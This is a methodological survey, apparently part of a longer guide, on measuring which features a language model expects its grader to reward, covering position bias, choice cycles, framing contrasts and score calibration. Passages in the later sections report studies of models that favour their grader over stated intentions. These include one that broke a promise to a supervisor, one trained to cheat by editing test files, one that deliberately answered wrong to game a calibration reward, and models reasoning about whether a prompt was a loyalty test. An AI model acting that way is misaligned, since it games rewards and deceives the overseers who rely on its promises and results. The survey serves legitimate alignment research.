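The two equations allow each pair to have its own bias, but they assume that a pair's effect is the same in both orders. This may be false, because a model that reads the plain version of an answer first may notice a compliment added to the second version more than it would in the opposite order.

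One pair in two orders can't test this assumption, since two unknowns can always fit two percentages exactly. Identical pairs can help, because they leave only the bias. Suppose that with two copies of the same program, the model picks the first copy 60% of the time. That gives a bias of 0.41, not 0.79. The remaining 0.39 means that snake_case has an effect of 0.98 when it comes first and 0.20 when it comes second. The estimate of 0.59 is still correct as an average of the two, but the model doesn't have one fixed preference that position merely shifts. (This check works only if the model treats the copies like any other pair.)

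If the effect varies from pair to pair, pooling also makes the average effect look smaller than it is, because the log-odds of the overall percentage are closer to zero than the average of the separate log-odds. This would happen with a model that gives snake_case a high probability of winning in Python and an even chance in JavaScript. Where the probabilities are available, the researcher can avoid this by computing $f$ for each pair and then averaging.

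The formula gives no estimate when a model's replies never vary. If the model always picks the second program, for example, the log-odds are infinite, and the researcher can conclude only that the bias is larger than the effect.

### What randomising the order fixes

Showing each pair once, in random order, takes fewer queries. Randomizing keeps position bias from systematically favoring either version, but a strong bias still pulls the share of wins toward 50%, and the replies to any single pair still reflect both the bias and the effect being measured.

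Recording the order in which the programs are shown recovers much of what is lost. A researcher can add a term to the regression from the previous section and set it to 1 in every comparison, so that its coefficient measures the bias toward program A, the one shown first. Alternating the order is also better than choosing it by coin toss. It takes no extra work and gives an exact balance, whereas 50 tosses give a split of 30 to 20 or worse about one time in five.

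If the order of the answers isn't balanced, the resulting bias can be larger than most of the effects being measured. *Ask Which, Not How Good* compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline, using four judges and both orders. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Across 53 published comparisons of win rates, the median improvement was 7.0 points, so the advantage of coming first was 1.23 times the typical improvement. Only 15.9% of the papers in the study's audit controlled the order.

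The advantage also varied across systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25. Some of that spread would appear even if the bias were constant on the log-odds scale, because a constant bias moves a 50% win rate more than a 10% one. Some is also noise, because each system had only about 20 test items. Because of this spread, a researcher can't correct results collected in only one order by subtracting 8.6 points from each.

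### Order effects in scores

Separate scores can also depend on the order of the items listed in the prompt. To measure this, Xu and colleagues rearranged the descriptions of a five-point scale so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A judge with no bias would then pick each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B picked the first 28% of the time and the last 17%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B picked the positions about equally often.

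When a prompt listed several criteria, moving one to a different position changed the average score Qwen3.5-9B gave on it by up to 0.80 points out of 5. That is large compared with the effects a minimal pair is likely to produce.

Order effects in scores are less of a problem for minimal pairs than position bias in choices is. A choice has to put the two programs in different positions, but two separate scoring questions can use the same list in the same order. Anything the order adds to both scores then cancels out when the researcher subtracts one from the other. It remains in each absolute score, which matters if the researcher wants to know what number the model expects the grader to give.

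Order effects may not cancel completely. When Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to the same prompt, averaging over many orders instead of using the usual one changed the top answer in 15% to 41% of prompts. Averaging probably caused some of those changes by breaking ties, since the usual order produced mostly whole-number scores.

One remedy for order bias on a five-point scale is to present the scores in ten different orders and average the replies. Five orders rotate the normal sequence (1-2-3-4-5, then 2-3-4-5-1, and so on), and the other five rotate the reversed sequence, so each score appears twice in each position. Random orders worked about as well as the balanced ones. Averaging over three orders gave about 70% of the improvement in agreement with human ratings, and five gave 87%, while repeating one fixed order ten times gave only 8%. Most of the improvement occurred in models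 with a strong bias.

Telling the model to ignore the order of the options left the bias almost unchanged, but showing it a worked example at each end of the scale reduced the bias by about a third. Asking for a single number from 0 to 10 avoids listing descriptions or criteria, but the model then has to infer what the numbers mean.

### Cycles

When a model compares more than two versions, its choices can also form a *cycle*, such as snake_case over camelCase, camelCase over capitals, and capitals over snake_case. At least one of these choices can't reflect a stable order of expected reward.

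If the model compares every pair among $n$ versions once, without ties, the number of cycles of three follows from how many comparisons each version won:

$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{s_i}{2}$$

Here $\binom{n}{3}$ is the number of groups of three, and $s_i$ is the number of wins for version $i$. A group of three has no cycle exactly when one member beats the other two, and the sum counts those groups. For example, if five naming styles win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons, there are $10 - (6 + 1 + 1) = 2$ cycles. Pokharel and colleagues recommend the coefficient of consistency, a classical measure equal to 1 minus the number of cycles divided by the largest number possible. Five versions can have at most five cycles, so the coefficient here is 0.6. Random guessing would produce cycles in a quarter of groups of three on average.

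Position bias alone can create cycles in a model's choices. If a model always picks the first program, and the researcher shows A before B, B before C and C before A, its choices form a cycle. Researchers should therefore combine the verdicts from both orders of each pair before counting cycles. When Brocai and Becker did this and treated a changed verdict as a tie, they found essentially no true cycles for any of six models on either collection of texts. In most of the remaining violations, which were milder, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. That pattern is reasonable if A and C differ enough for the model to separate them, but B is too close to either one.

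In the results from Feng and colleagues, most of the inconsistency also comes from models giving conflicting replies when the order of two answers is swapped. They counted how many replies a model would have to change for all its verdicts on six answers to fit a single ranking that allows ties. Six answers make 15 pairs, which gives 30 replies when each pair is shown in both orders. On the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have had to change 4.1 replies on average. It gave conflicting replies to about 3.75 of the 15 pairs, and each conflict requires at least one change, which leaves about 0.3 changes for contradictions between different pairs. For GPT-5-Chat, conflicts between the two orders account for 6.5 of the 6.7 changes.

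If choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, cycles should occur mostly among versions that are close in perceived reward. Pokharel and colleagues prove that when versions are evenly spaced in perceived reward, the number of cycles grows in proportion to the number of versions, while the number of groups of three grows with its cube. The share of groups with a cycle should therefore fall quickly as a researcher adds versions. In real data from three small open models that prioritised homeless households and emergency patients, the share stayed roughly constant. This isn't strong evidence against the Bradley-Terry model, because the smaller sets were random samples from the larger ones, which keeps the expected share of cycles the same whatever causes them.

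Feng and colleagues had the judge write its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair, which reduced conflicts between the two orders by 16%. A researcher could similarly ask the model to write down what its grader rewards before it makes any choices. This would probably make the choices more consistent, but it could also lead the model to treat a passing guess about the grader as a rule for every choice.

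Inconsistency on close pairs often does little harm to an overall ranking, because under the Bradley-Terry model, reversing one verdict changes the log-likelihood of the data only by the gap between the two items' scores. Across Brocai and Becker's 12 combinations of model and text collection, the accuracy of the final ranking correlated at 0.90 with consistency on the farthest pairs but at only 0.25 with consistency on the closest. On the reading texts, Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict after the order of the two texts was swapped in just 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet their rankings agreed with the teachers' about equally well.

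The importance of errors on close pairs depends on the research question. A researcher who wants to rank 50 features by how much the model expects the grader to reward them can tolerate many errors between features with similar expected rewards. But if the question is whether the model expects snake_case to beat camelCase, the researcher needs a reliable answer about that one close pair, and answers about distant pairs can't make up for an unreliable one.

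## Whose preference the question asks for

If a model picks the snake_case program whichever program comes first, position alone doesn't explain the choice, but the choice may still reflect the model's own coding preference rather than a belief about its grader. A researcher can check by showing the same two programs again and changing whose preference the question asks about.

| The question asks which program would be preferred by | A sincere reply reports |
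|---|---|
| "your grader" | a belief about whatever scores the model's outputs |
| "the reward model used in training" | a belief about one kind of grader, which a model trained only against tests never had |
| "a human rater" | a belief about people who judge answers for a developer |
| "the user" | a belief about the person the answer is for |
| "the developer" | a belief about what the company training the model intends |
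| "you" | the model's own view of quality |

If the model picks snake_case for itself and camelCase for its grader, its own view of quality can't explain the second reply. If it picks snake_case for the developer and camelCase for the grader, it seems to believe that the grader rewards something the developer doesn't want, which is the kind of flaw engineers would most want to find. A model might also pick snake_case for "the reward model" but call the programs equal for "your grader", perhaps because it associates "grader" with unit tests, which ignore variable names. It might expect a human rater to apply Python's style guide, and a user to want whatever the rest of the project uses.

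These readings assume that the model understands the labels as the researcher does. Højmark and colleagues argue that any capable model has good reason to represent the user, the grader and the developer, because it talks to the user, the grader scores it and the developer shapes it. They concede that nobody knows how closely a description has to match the model's own concepts. Trying several names for the same party is therefore worthwhile.

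### What identical replies leave open

Suppose the model picks snake_case equally often when asked what its grader would prefer and when asked what a human rater would prefer. It may have no separate belief about the grader and answer all such questions from its own view of quality. Or it may believe that the grader shares human preferences, which would be reasonable if the grader is a reward model, because developers train reward models on people's choices.

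To separate these explanations, the researcher needs pairs on which the grader and people are known to disagree, such as those where Skywork-V2-8B rewards an answer with invented details, rather than more pairs like the Python one. A model that still gives identical replies on those pairs either has no separate belief about its grader or has a wrong one.

Such disagreements can be large when the grader is a language model. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by reasoning models with stories by models that don't reason before answering. People favoured the reasoning model's story in 58.0% of their votes. Five versions of a model judge favoured it in 87.4% to 98.8% of the comparisons where they picked a winner. For DeepSeek's two models, people leaned toward the non-reasoning one, while the judge favoured the reasoning one 95.0% of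 the time. Where people and the judge disagree, a model trained against that judge would be wrong about one of them if it gave the same reply for "your grader" and "a human rater".

Identical replies can also mean that the model ignored the party named. To rule this out, the researcher can include a party whose preference the question states, such as "a reviewer who rejects any name containing an underscore". If the model picks snake_case for that reviewer too, its other replies are weak evidence about anyone's preferences.

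### The framing contrast

The *framing contrast* is the feature effect under the grader framing minus the feature effect under the human framing. For choices, with each effect in log-odds,

$$C = \ln\frac{P_{\text{grader}}}{1-P_{\text{grader}}} - \ln\frac{P_{\text{human}}}{1-P_{\text{human}}}$$

where $P_{\text{grader}}$ is the probability that the model picks snake_case when the question is about its grader, and $P_{\text{human}}$ is the probability when the question is about a human rater. Both should come from balanced orders, so that position bias doesn't distort them.

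If the model picks snake_case 85% of the time for its grader and 60% of the time for a human rater, then

$$C = \ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} - \ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} = 1.735 - 0.405 = 1.33$$

The odds of picking snake_case are 5.67 to 1 under the grader framing and 1.5 to 1 under the human framing, an odds ratio of about 3.8. Without the human framing, a researcher would have attributed the grader framing's full log-odds of 1.735 to a belief about the grader, but about a quarter of that also appears when the question is about people.

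Log-odds are more useful here than percentage points, which compress differences near 0% and 100%. If the model already picked a feature 95% of the time for a human rater, a log-odds contrast of 1.33 would raise that only to 98.6%.

A contrast contains the sampling error of two estimates. If each percentage in the example comes from 100 independent replies, the 95% interval for $C$ runs from about 0.65 to 2.01, or odds ratios from 1.9 to 7.5. Using the same pairs under both framings reduces this error by removing differences between pairs. Single pairs are rarely worth interpreting, because a model's verdict on the same pair can vary. When Yagubyan repeated the same comparisons, GPT-4o-mini departed from its usual verdict 0% of the time on some questions and 46% of the time on another.

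Asking about "a human rater" is also ambiguous because raters disagree. Suppose 60% of raters prefer snake_case and a reward model has been fit perfectly to their choices. It will score the snake_case program higher every time. A language model with this information could correctly pick snake_case 100% of the time for the reward model and 60% of the time for a human rater, if it answered for a different rater each time. The two rates would differ by 40 percentage points even though the reward model was trained entirely on those raters' choices. Asking what "most human raters" would prefer avoids this, since both questions then have a single correct answer.

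### Reading the contrast from scores

Predicted scores need the same comparison, because an 8 for snake_case and a 7 for camelCase may also reflect the model's own preference. But changing the framing can raise or lower all the scores together, and this shift is easy to mistake for a belief about the feature.

Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured a shift of this kind in *Beyond Consensus*. They had six models score 600 Korean essays and 700 news summaries from 1 to 5, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one that cast the model as a strict judge. The strict prompt lowered the average essay score from 3.35 to 2.73 and the average summary score from 3.94 to 3.67. Summary scores may have fallen less because the ordinary prompt for summaries already asked for a "strict and consistent evaluator". The strict prompt barely changed the rank correlation with human ratings, which went from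 0.504 to 0.499 for essays and from 0.458 to 0.447 for summaries.

"Your grader" may suggest a stricter judge than "a human rater" does. Suppose the model predicts these scores:

| Framing | snake_case | camelCase | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your grader | 6.5 | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| A human rater | 8.3 | 8.0 | 0.3 |

The model expects both programs to score lower under the grader framing, so the snake_case program's 1.8-point drop does not by itself show that the model believes the grader dislikes snake_case. The framing contrast is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 points in favour of snake_case.

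Subtracting within each framing removes the offset only if the scores stay away from the ends of the scale. If the model treats human raters as generous and predicts a 10 for both programs, the human effect disappears and the contrast looks too large. Subtraction also doesn't correct for a change in how widely the model spreads its scores. Suppose deleting the program's last line lowers the score by 6 points under the grader framing and 3 under the human one. As a fraction of that drop, the effect of snake_case is 0.13 for the grader and 0.10 for the human rater, so most of the contrast could come from the wider spread. This correction assumes that the grader and the rater penalize a broken program equally.

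Choices avoid the offset because the model gives no score that could shift. They have a milder version of the spread problem, since noisier replies under one framing pull that framing's log-odds toward zero.

### Published tests of evaluator wording

No published study appears to have shown a model the same answers and asked both what "your grader" would prefer and what "a human rater" would prefer. The closest studies change the judge's role or point of view.

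In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), models judged whether an argument would change someone's mind, either as the person being persuaded or as an observer. Models found the argument less persuasive as observers, whereas people tend to think others are easier to persuade than they are. When models judged as observers, the length of the original post also predicted their judgments much less strongly, while the coefficient for the length of the reply moved further from the human coefficient. A framing can therefore change the effect of one feature and not another, so a contrast measured for variable names can't be assumed to hold for length.

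*Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) gave models various assessor roles and had them judge whether search results were relevant. The roles didn't consistently bring the models' judgments closer to people's. The effect depended on the model, dataset and role, and Llama-3.1-8B agreed with people much less in nearly every role. So with a small model, a difference between two framings may show only that role descriptions disrupt its judgment.

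Other studies have varied who supposedly *wrote* the text, which is separate from whose preference the question asks for but affects how to word that question. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, collected 192,000 assessments of 4,800 statements from four models. The models agreed closely when they didn't know the source, but much less when the prompt attributed a statement to another model or to a person of a given nationality. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) varied the label and the true author independently. Judges gave their own work an average of 5.16 when it was labeled as theirs and 4.60 when it was labeled as another model's. With the same two labels, work by another model averaged 5.09 and 4.52. Changing the label therefore moved the score by almost 0.6 points, while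 changing the true author moved it by less than 0.1.

The labels on the two programs should therefore stay the same across framings. Asking how "your grader" would score "your answer" in one framing and how "a human rater" would score "this answer" in another changes both the scorer and the label on the answer.

### Teaching a model what its grader wants

The closest experiment on real training checkpoints is a July 2026 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. Højmark and colleagues gave models new beliefs about several parties' preferences, then measured whose preferences the models followed.

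Their method, *synthetic document finetuning*, trains a model further on invented articles, memos, transcripts and other documents that treat some claim as fact. The researchers wrote about the preferences of four parties: an OpenAI code grader, the worldwide community of people who code with language models, OpenAI's leadership, and the European Union. The EU was a control that the researchers expected to matter little to a model writing code, and its documents described an invented "Digital Code Clarity Act". Each party favoured one option in a neutral Python choice, such as single or double quotation marks, or list comprehensions (a one-line way to build a list) or explicit loops. About 4,600 documents supported each claim. They described only what a party preferred, never how a model behaved, so that the model had no behaviour to copy.

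Each comparison used two copies of a model. One learned that the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ while another party $D$ prefers the opposite, $\neg f$. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is how often the copy's code shows $f$. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Any general liking for $f$ raises both rates and tends to cancel. The researchers mostly reported the gap in log-odds, for the same reason that the framing contrast uses them.

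To check that the method could identify a known loyalty, the researchers first trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, the users and the leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps always favoured the party each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly toward the grader on average. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader.

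They then tested four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, using 36 finetuned copies of each and 14 sets of coding tasks. The gaps in favour of the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoints, while gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The model therefore wasn't simply becoming more obedient to whoever its documents described.

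Another test replaced the style choice with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. To get the access it needed, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish the task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Learned that the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Learned the reverse | Gap in log-odds |
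|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Even without the documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise at close to the 87% rate, so they didn't make it more dishonest. It became far more honest when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a safety report, also showed a small gap early and a large one late.

Training a model to cheat on tests also increased its sensitivity to the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that learned to pass coding tasks by editing the test files. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had independently judged that the Kimi version had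 learned to cheat less deeply.

The evidence that the gap grew during ordinary training comes from a single run. Some documents may also have been more convincing than others. This could bias the gap at any one checkpoint, but it wouldn't easily explain why the gap grew when the documents stayed the same.

### From behaviour to stated belief

The gap measures how a model acts on a belief, while the framing contrast measures what it reports, and one can change without the other. When the researchers asked the o3 checkpoints directly which style the grader preferred, all four gave the answer from the documents nearly every time, but the later checkpoints followed the grader more in their behaviour. An accurate reply to "which would your grader prefer?" therefore doesn't show that the model will act on it. Nor do the 87% and 9% show how accurately any model can describe its real grader.

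The design does carry over. Both measures need a second party, because a model that favours snake_case for its grader may favour it for everyone. The EU law also has a useful counterpart in questioning. A researcher can ask about a party with no known view on variable names, such as a national tax office, and see which program the model picks by default. (The fictional-bias experiment mentioned earlier used control entities for a similar purpose.)

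In the same study, researchers took the version of gpt-oss-120b that pleased OpenAI's leadership and taught it that EU law prefers comprehensions while the leadership prefers loops. The model was right 99% of the time when asked what the leadership prefers, but only 31% of the time when asked what EU law prefers. In a third of its replies about EU law, it swapped the two preferences. In another 18%, it recalled both correctly, then reasoned about what the leadership would want to hear and answered "loops".

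The model could learn the fact about EU law, since it answered correctly every time when the researchers repeated the training without the competing leadership documents. After the original training, its tendency to favor one party distorted its answers about another.

If a strongly reward-seeking model gives its grader's preference even when asked about human raters, the contrast between the two framings will shrink toward zero. The models whose beliefs about reward matter most could then appear to have no separate belief about the grader.

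### Beliefs that spread between parties

Højmark and colleagues first tried a simpler design that taught a model about only one party at a time. It failed because behaviour shifted by roughly the same amount whichever party the documents described. The models' reasoning showed that they turned a belief about one party's preference into a belief about another's, which the researchers call *belief transfer*. For example, after reading that EU law required comprehensions, the leadership-pleasing version concluded that OpenAI's leadership must want to comply, and wrote comprehensions to please them.

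Some of this may be a side effect of finetuning, but some is ordinary inference. A model that learns its grader rewards snake_case could reasonably infer that users like it too, since graders are supposed to reward what users want. Højmark and colleagues point out that the training may also just make a feature more salient to the model. Giving the grader and users opposite preferences in the same set of documents weakens both explanations.

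Models also draw such inferences when they have no good reason to. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), models saw people choose, for example, 28 units of one invented currency over 26 of another. The larger amount explains the choice, but GPT-4o inferred in every query that people liked the currency itself. Models later favoured that currency in their own choices, even though it was irrelevant (a standardised effect of 0.72). The effect was similar (0.82) when people really preferred one currency. The effect weakened as following the supposed preference became more expensive.

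A researcher questioning an existing model can't assign opposite preferences to its grader and to human raters, but can avoid encouraging the model to transfer its beliefs about one to the other. Each framing should have its own conversation, since a model that has just answered for its grader may reuse the reply for a human rater, or change it because a second question seems to call for a different answer. The prompt also shouldn't mention that the grader learned from human ratings, because the model might then infer one preference from the other. Even with these precautions, a contrast near zero between the framings is weaker evidence than a large one, because transfer is more likely to hide a difference than to create one.

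### Questions that look like tests

Stating the preferences in the prompt would take far fewer resources than training on thousands of documents, and Højmark and colleagues tried this too. They gave models short Python tasks with a note that the grader rewards one style and another party prefers the opposite, then swapped the preferences and measured the gap.

The method worked when the researchers also told the model whom to please. Instructions to maximise the grader's reward, or to satisfy the users or the leadership, mostly produced gaps of 90 points or more in the right direction. Without such an instruction, the o3 checkpoints still favoured the grader, but the results no longer matched those from the documents. When the note was in the user's message, the gap between the grader and the users rose from 56 points in the early checkpoint to 69 in the late one, while the gap between the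 grader and the leadership fell from 50 to 48. When the note was in the more authoritative system or developer message, the early checkpoint had larger gaps than the late one.

GPT-5.5's results depended on a single line of text. With the note in the user's message, it favoured the grader over users by 40 points and over the leadership by 19. When the researchers added a prefix that labelled the task "subtle_bug", which hinted at a hidden purpose, it favoured users over the grader by 5 points and the leadership over the grader by 9.

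The researchers' main explanation is that models increasingly reason about the purpose of such a prompt. In one transcript, the late o3 checkpoint reasoned that double quotation marks would earn the better score, considered whether the exercise was testing its loyalty to OpenAI, and used single ones. Few transcripts from the o3 checkpoints were this clear. More often, long reasoning about the evaluation made it impossible to tell why the model chose its answer. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its gaps for an unrelated reason.

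A question about reward beliefs shouldn't state what the grader prefers, so it avoids the most suspicious part of these prompts. But the word "grader" may be enough to make a model treat the question as a test, and "a human rater" may do so less. That difference alone could produce a contrast between the two framings. A third framing, such as "the grader another company uses to train its model", can help separate this effect from the effect of training. It sounds just as much like a test, but the model has no training experience of that grader. If the model picks snake_case 85% of the time for both graders and 60% of the time for human raters, the contrast probably comes from a general idea of graders, or from the word itself, rather than from anything the model learned about its own grader.

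The researcher should also keep the rest of the prompt fixed, including which message contains the question, and test each framing in several wordings. If the model's answers vary as much between paraphrases of "your grader" as they do between "your grader" and "a human rater", the difference between the two framings may have nothing to do with whose preference the model was predicting.

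## How accurate predicted scores are

One accuracy figure is rarely enough to describe how well a model predicts its grader's scores, because the predictions can be bad in one respect and almost perfect in another.

### Level, spread, order and difference

Suppose a model predicts scores for snake_case and camelCase answers to two different prompts.

| Answer | Predicted score | Grader's score |
|---|---|---|
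| Prompt 1, camelCase | 8 | 5 |
| Prompt 1, snake_case | 8 | 6 |
| Prompt 2, snake_case | 9 | 7 |
| Prompt 2, camelCase | 7 | 4 |

The *level* of the predictions is too high, since they average 8 and the real scores average 5.5. Their *spread* is too narrow, at 2 points from lowest to highest instead of 3. Their *order* is almost perfect. Of the six comparisons among the four answers, the predictions get five right and tie on the other. A feature's effect depends on the *difference within a pair*. The model predicts that snake_case adds 0 points on the first prompt and 2 on the second, when it really adds 1 and 3. Taking differences cancels the error in level, but the average predicted effect is 1 point, half the real average of 2.

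These predictions do poorly on one common summary measure and well on another. Their mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and real scores, is 2.5 points. Guessing 5.5 every time would give an error of only 1 point, even though it gives no information about which answers score higher. The correlation between predicted and real scores is 0.95, which makes the predictions look excellent because correlation doesn't depend on level or spread.

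Real model judges can also order answers well while scoring them inaccurately. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 setups of models acting as judges with ratings from workers experienced in the relevant job. All 33 ordered answers better than chance, but the share of answers they rated acceptable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, compared with 61.1% for the workers. On a nine-point scale, Claude Opus 4.7 scored answers an average of 3.2 points lower than the workers did, and one fine-tuned model scored them 1.2 points higher, yet the two were equally good at ordering pairs. GPT-OSS-120B's average score was almost the same as the workers', but it accepted 78.4% of the answers because its scores clustered around the cutoff for acceptability.

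### Checking predicted probabilities

If the model gives a probability that the grader prefers the snake_case program, the researcher can use the *Brier score*, the average squared error:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability for pair $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the grader prefers snake_case and 0 if it doesn't. Lower Brier scores are better. A prediction of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong. A model that always answers 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25.

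A *reliability curve* shows which predicted values are inaccurate. To draw one, the researcher groups the predictions by size and plots how often the grader preferred snake_case in each group. Afrin and Shihab (2026) write in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that when a judge of correctness gives cases a probability of 0.8, about 80% of them should be correct. The average gap between the curve and perfect agreement is the *expected calibration error*. Landesberg used this kind of measure to compare ways of getting probabilities from a judge.

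Calibration error should not be the only measure. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports it but does not use it to compare methods, because a constant guess can reduce it to zero. If the grader prefers snake_case in 60% of pairs, a model that answers 0.6 every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. A model that answers 0.9 for half the pairs and 0.3 for the rest, and is right about both rates, is equally well calibrated. Its Brier score is better, at 0.15, because it can partly tell which pairs the grader will prefer snake_case in.

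### Training a model to predict its grader

*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a model can predict its own grader's scores. In its method, Self-Evaluation Elicitation, a small language model answers an open-ended prompt and then predicts the answer's scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each as a whole number from 0 to 9. The grader, GPT-5.4, scores the same answer on the same attributes without seeing the predictions. Its scores also supply the reward in training.

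The researchers measure agreement with

$$\text{calibration} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{MAE}}{9}\right)^2$$

where MAE is the mean absolute error over the five attributes and 9 is the largest possible error. Perfect predictions give 1, an average error of one point gives 0.79, and an error of three points gives 0.44. (The square is meant to punish large errors more heavily, but it does the reverse. The first point of error costs 0.21 and the fourth only 0.14.)

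Before any of this training, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 0.50 to 0.70 on three sets of open-ended prompts, with only a few examples to show it the format. This corresponds to errors of roughly 1.5 to 2.6 points per attribute. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ability is largely present in the base model and only needs to be elicited.

The lower end of that range is weak evidence. If GPT-5.4's scores were spread evenly from 0 to 9, always guessing 5 would give an average error of 2.5 points and a calibration of about 0.52. The researchers compare the model with random guessing, which is much easier to beat than always guessing a sensible constant. In both worked examples, the untrained model gave itself 8 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity. One answer wrongly called the AK-47 a bullpup rifle, and GPT-5.4 gave it 1 for correctness. The other suggested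 clearing browser cookies to fix a desktop flashcard program, and got 2 for correctness.

Training alternates between two phases:

- In the reinforcement learning phase, the answer's quality makes up 70% of the reward and the calibration formula 30%. A reply whose predictions are missing or malformed gets −1.
- In the distillation phase, the researchers take the answers from the previous phase, replace the predicted scores with GPT-5.4's real ones, and train the model to write those. Only the score tokens count toward the loss. The researchers also sample evenly across attributes and score ranges, since a model that saw mostly middling scores would learn to predict the middle and little else.

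After 15 rounds on the same 160 prompts, the average error fell by 0.25 to 0.66 points, depending on the benchmark. On held-out prompts from HelpSteer2, the dataset that supplied the training prompts, calibration rose from 0.63 to 0.73, compared with 0.68 for reinforcement learning alone on about 5,000 prompts. Llama-3-8B rose from 0.50 to 0.75 on the same test. Each result comes from a single training run. Although the method used only 160 prompts, the model wrote eight answers to each one in every round, so the grader, GPT-5.4, had to score up to 19,200 answers.

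A model can also improve its predictions by making its answers more predictable. In an extreme case from *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a small Qwen model rewarded only for its Brier score learned to answer almost every question wrong and to predict that it would be wrong, reaching a Brier score of 0.0001. The method in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the forerunner of the one used by Zhang and colleagues, rewards both correct answers and accurate confidence, so a model can't increase its reward by failing deliberately.

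Predictability does not seem to explain most of the improvement on HelpSteer2. Distillation without reinforcement learning raised calibration there to 0.70 and left answer quality almost unchanged. On the other three benchmarks, distillation alone lowered answer quality by 0.08 to 0.10, so restricting the loss to the score tokens doesn't fully preserve answer quality.

### Knowledge of the grader or a sense of quality

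Zhang and colleagues also had two other models that played no part in training, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, score the Qwen models' answers. The table shows calibration before and after training.

| Prompts | GPT-5.4 (the grader) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 0.63 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.67 | 0.65 → 0.71 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.70 → 0.75 | 0.61 → 0.70 | 0.65 → 0.69 |
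| Arena-Hard | 0.52 → 0.61 | 0.44 → 0.55 | 0.52 → 0.61 |
| WildBench | 0.50 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.52 → 0.62 |

On three of the four sets, training the model to predict GPT-5.4's scores improved its agreement with Claude's scores more than its agreement with GPT-5.4's. On WildBench, the trained model's predictions were slightly closer to Gemini's scores than to GPT-5.4's. The researchers take this as a sign that the model has a transferable notion of quality rather than just knowing one judge's preferences.

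This is useful for anyone who wants a model that can criticise its own work, but it is a problem for studying reward beliefs, because an accurate predicted score doesn't by itself show that a model has learned anything specific about its grader. If the model had learned GPT-5.4's particular grading tendencies, its advantage in predicting GPT-5.4's scores over Claude's should have grown with training, but on three sets it shrank. The prompt may have contributed, since it asks for a "self-evaluation" and never mentions a grader.

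As with choices, the informative answers are those on which the grader disagrees with other judges. With scores, a researcher can use a whole dataset to test whether the model has knowledge specific to this grader, by checking whether its predictions correlate with the grader's score minus the other judges' average.

### Accurate across prompts, poor within them

Predicted scores can also look accurate because they reflect which *prompts* tend to get high-scoring answers. Landesberg had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts and compared its scores with reference ratings. The overall correlation was 0.47. Subtracting each prompt's average from both the scores and the ratings lowered it to 0.27.

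Choosing the answer with the highest predicted score out of four (*best-of-N* selection) captured only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. The answer GPT-5 scored highest was the best one 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference ratings. Some prompts get only poor answers, and predicting which ones raises the overall correlation but doesn't help choose between two answers to the same prompt.

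Easy cases can hide poor accuracy on harder ones. When Landesberg included answers written to be unhelpful, the overall correlation rose to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the other answers apart. The two answers in a minimal pair share a prompt and usually differ only slightly, so a researcher who wants to rely on predicted differences should measure accuracy within prompts and on close pairs.

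With only two answers, direct comparison recovered much of the lost information, capturing 61% of the available improvement against 21% for scores. With four answers, GPT-5 compared every pair and Landesberg combined the results, but this did worse than scores (69% against 80%, on only 40 prompts). The same reversal occurred with GPT-4.1-mini. So a method that does better on single pairs doesn't necessarily rank several answers better.

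### The same answer in another language

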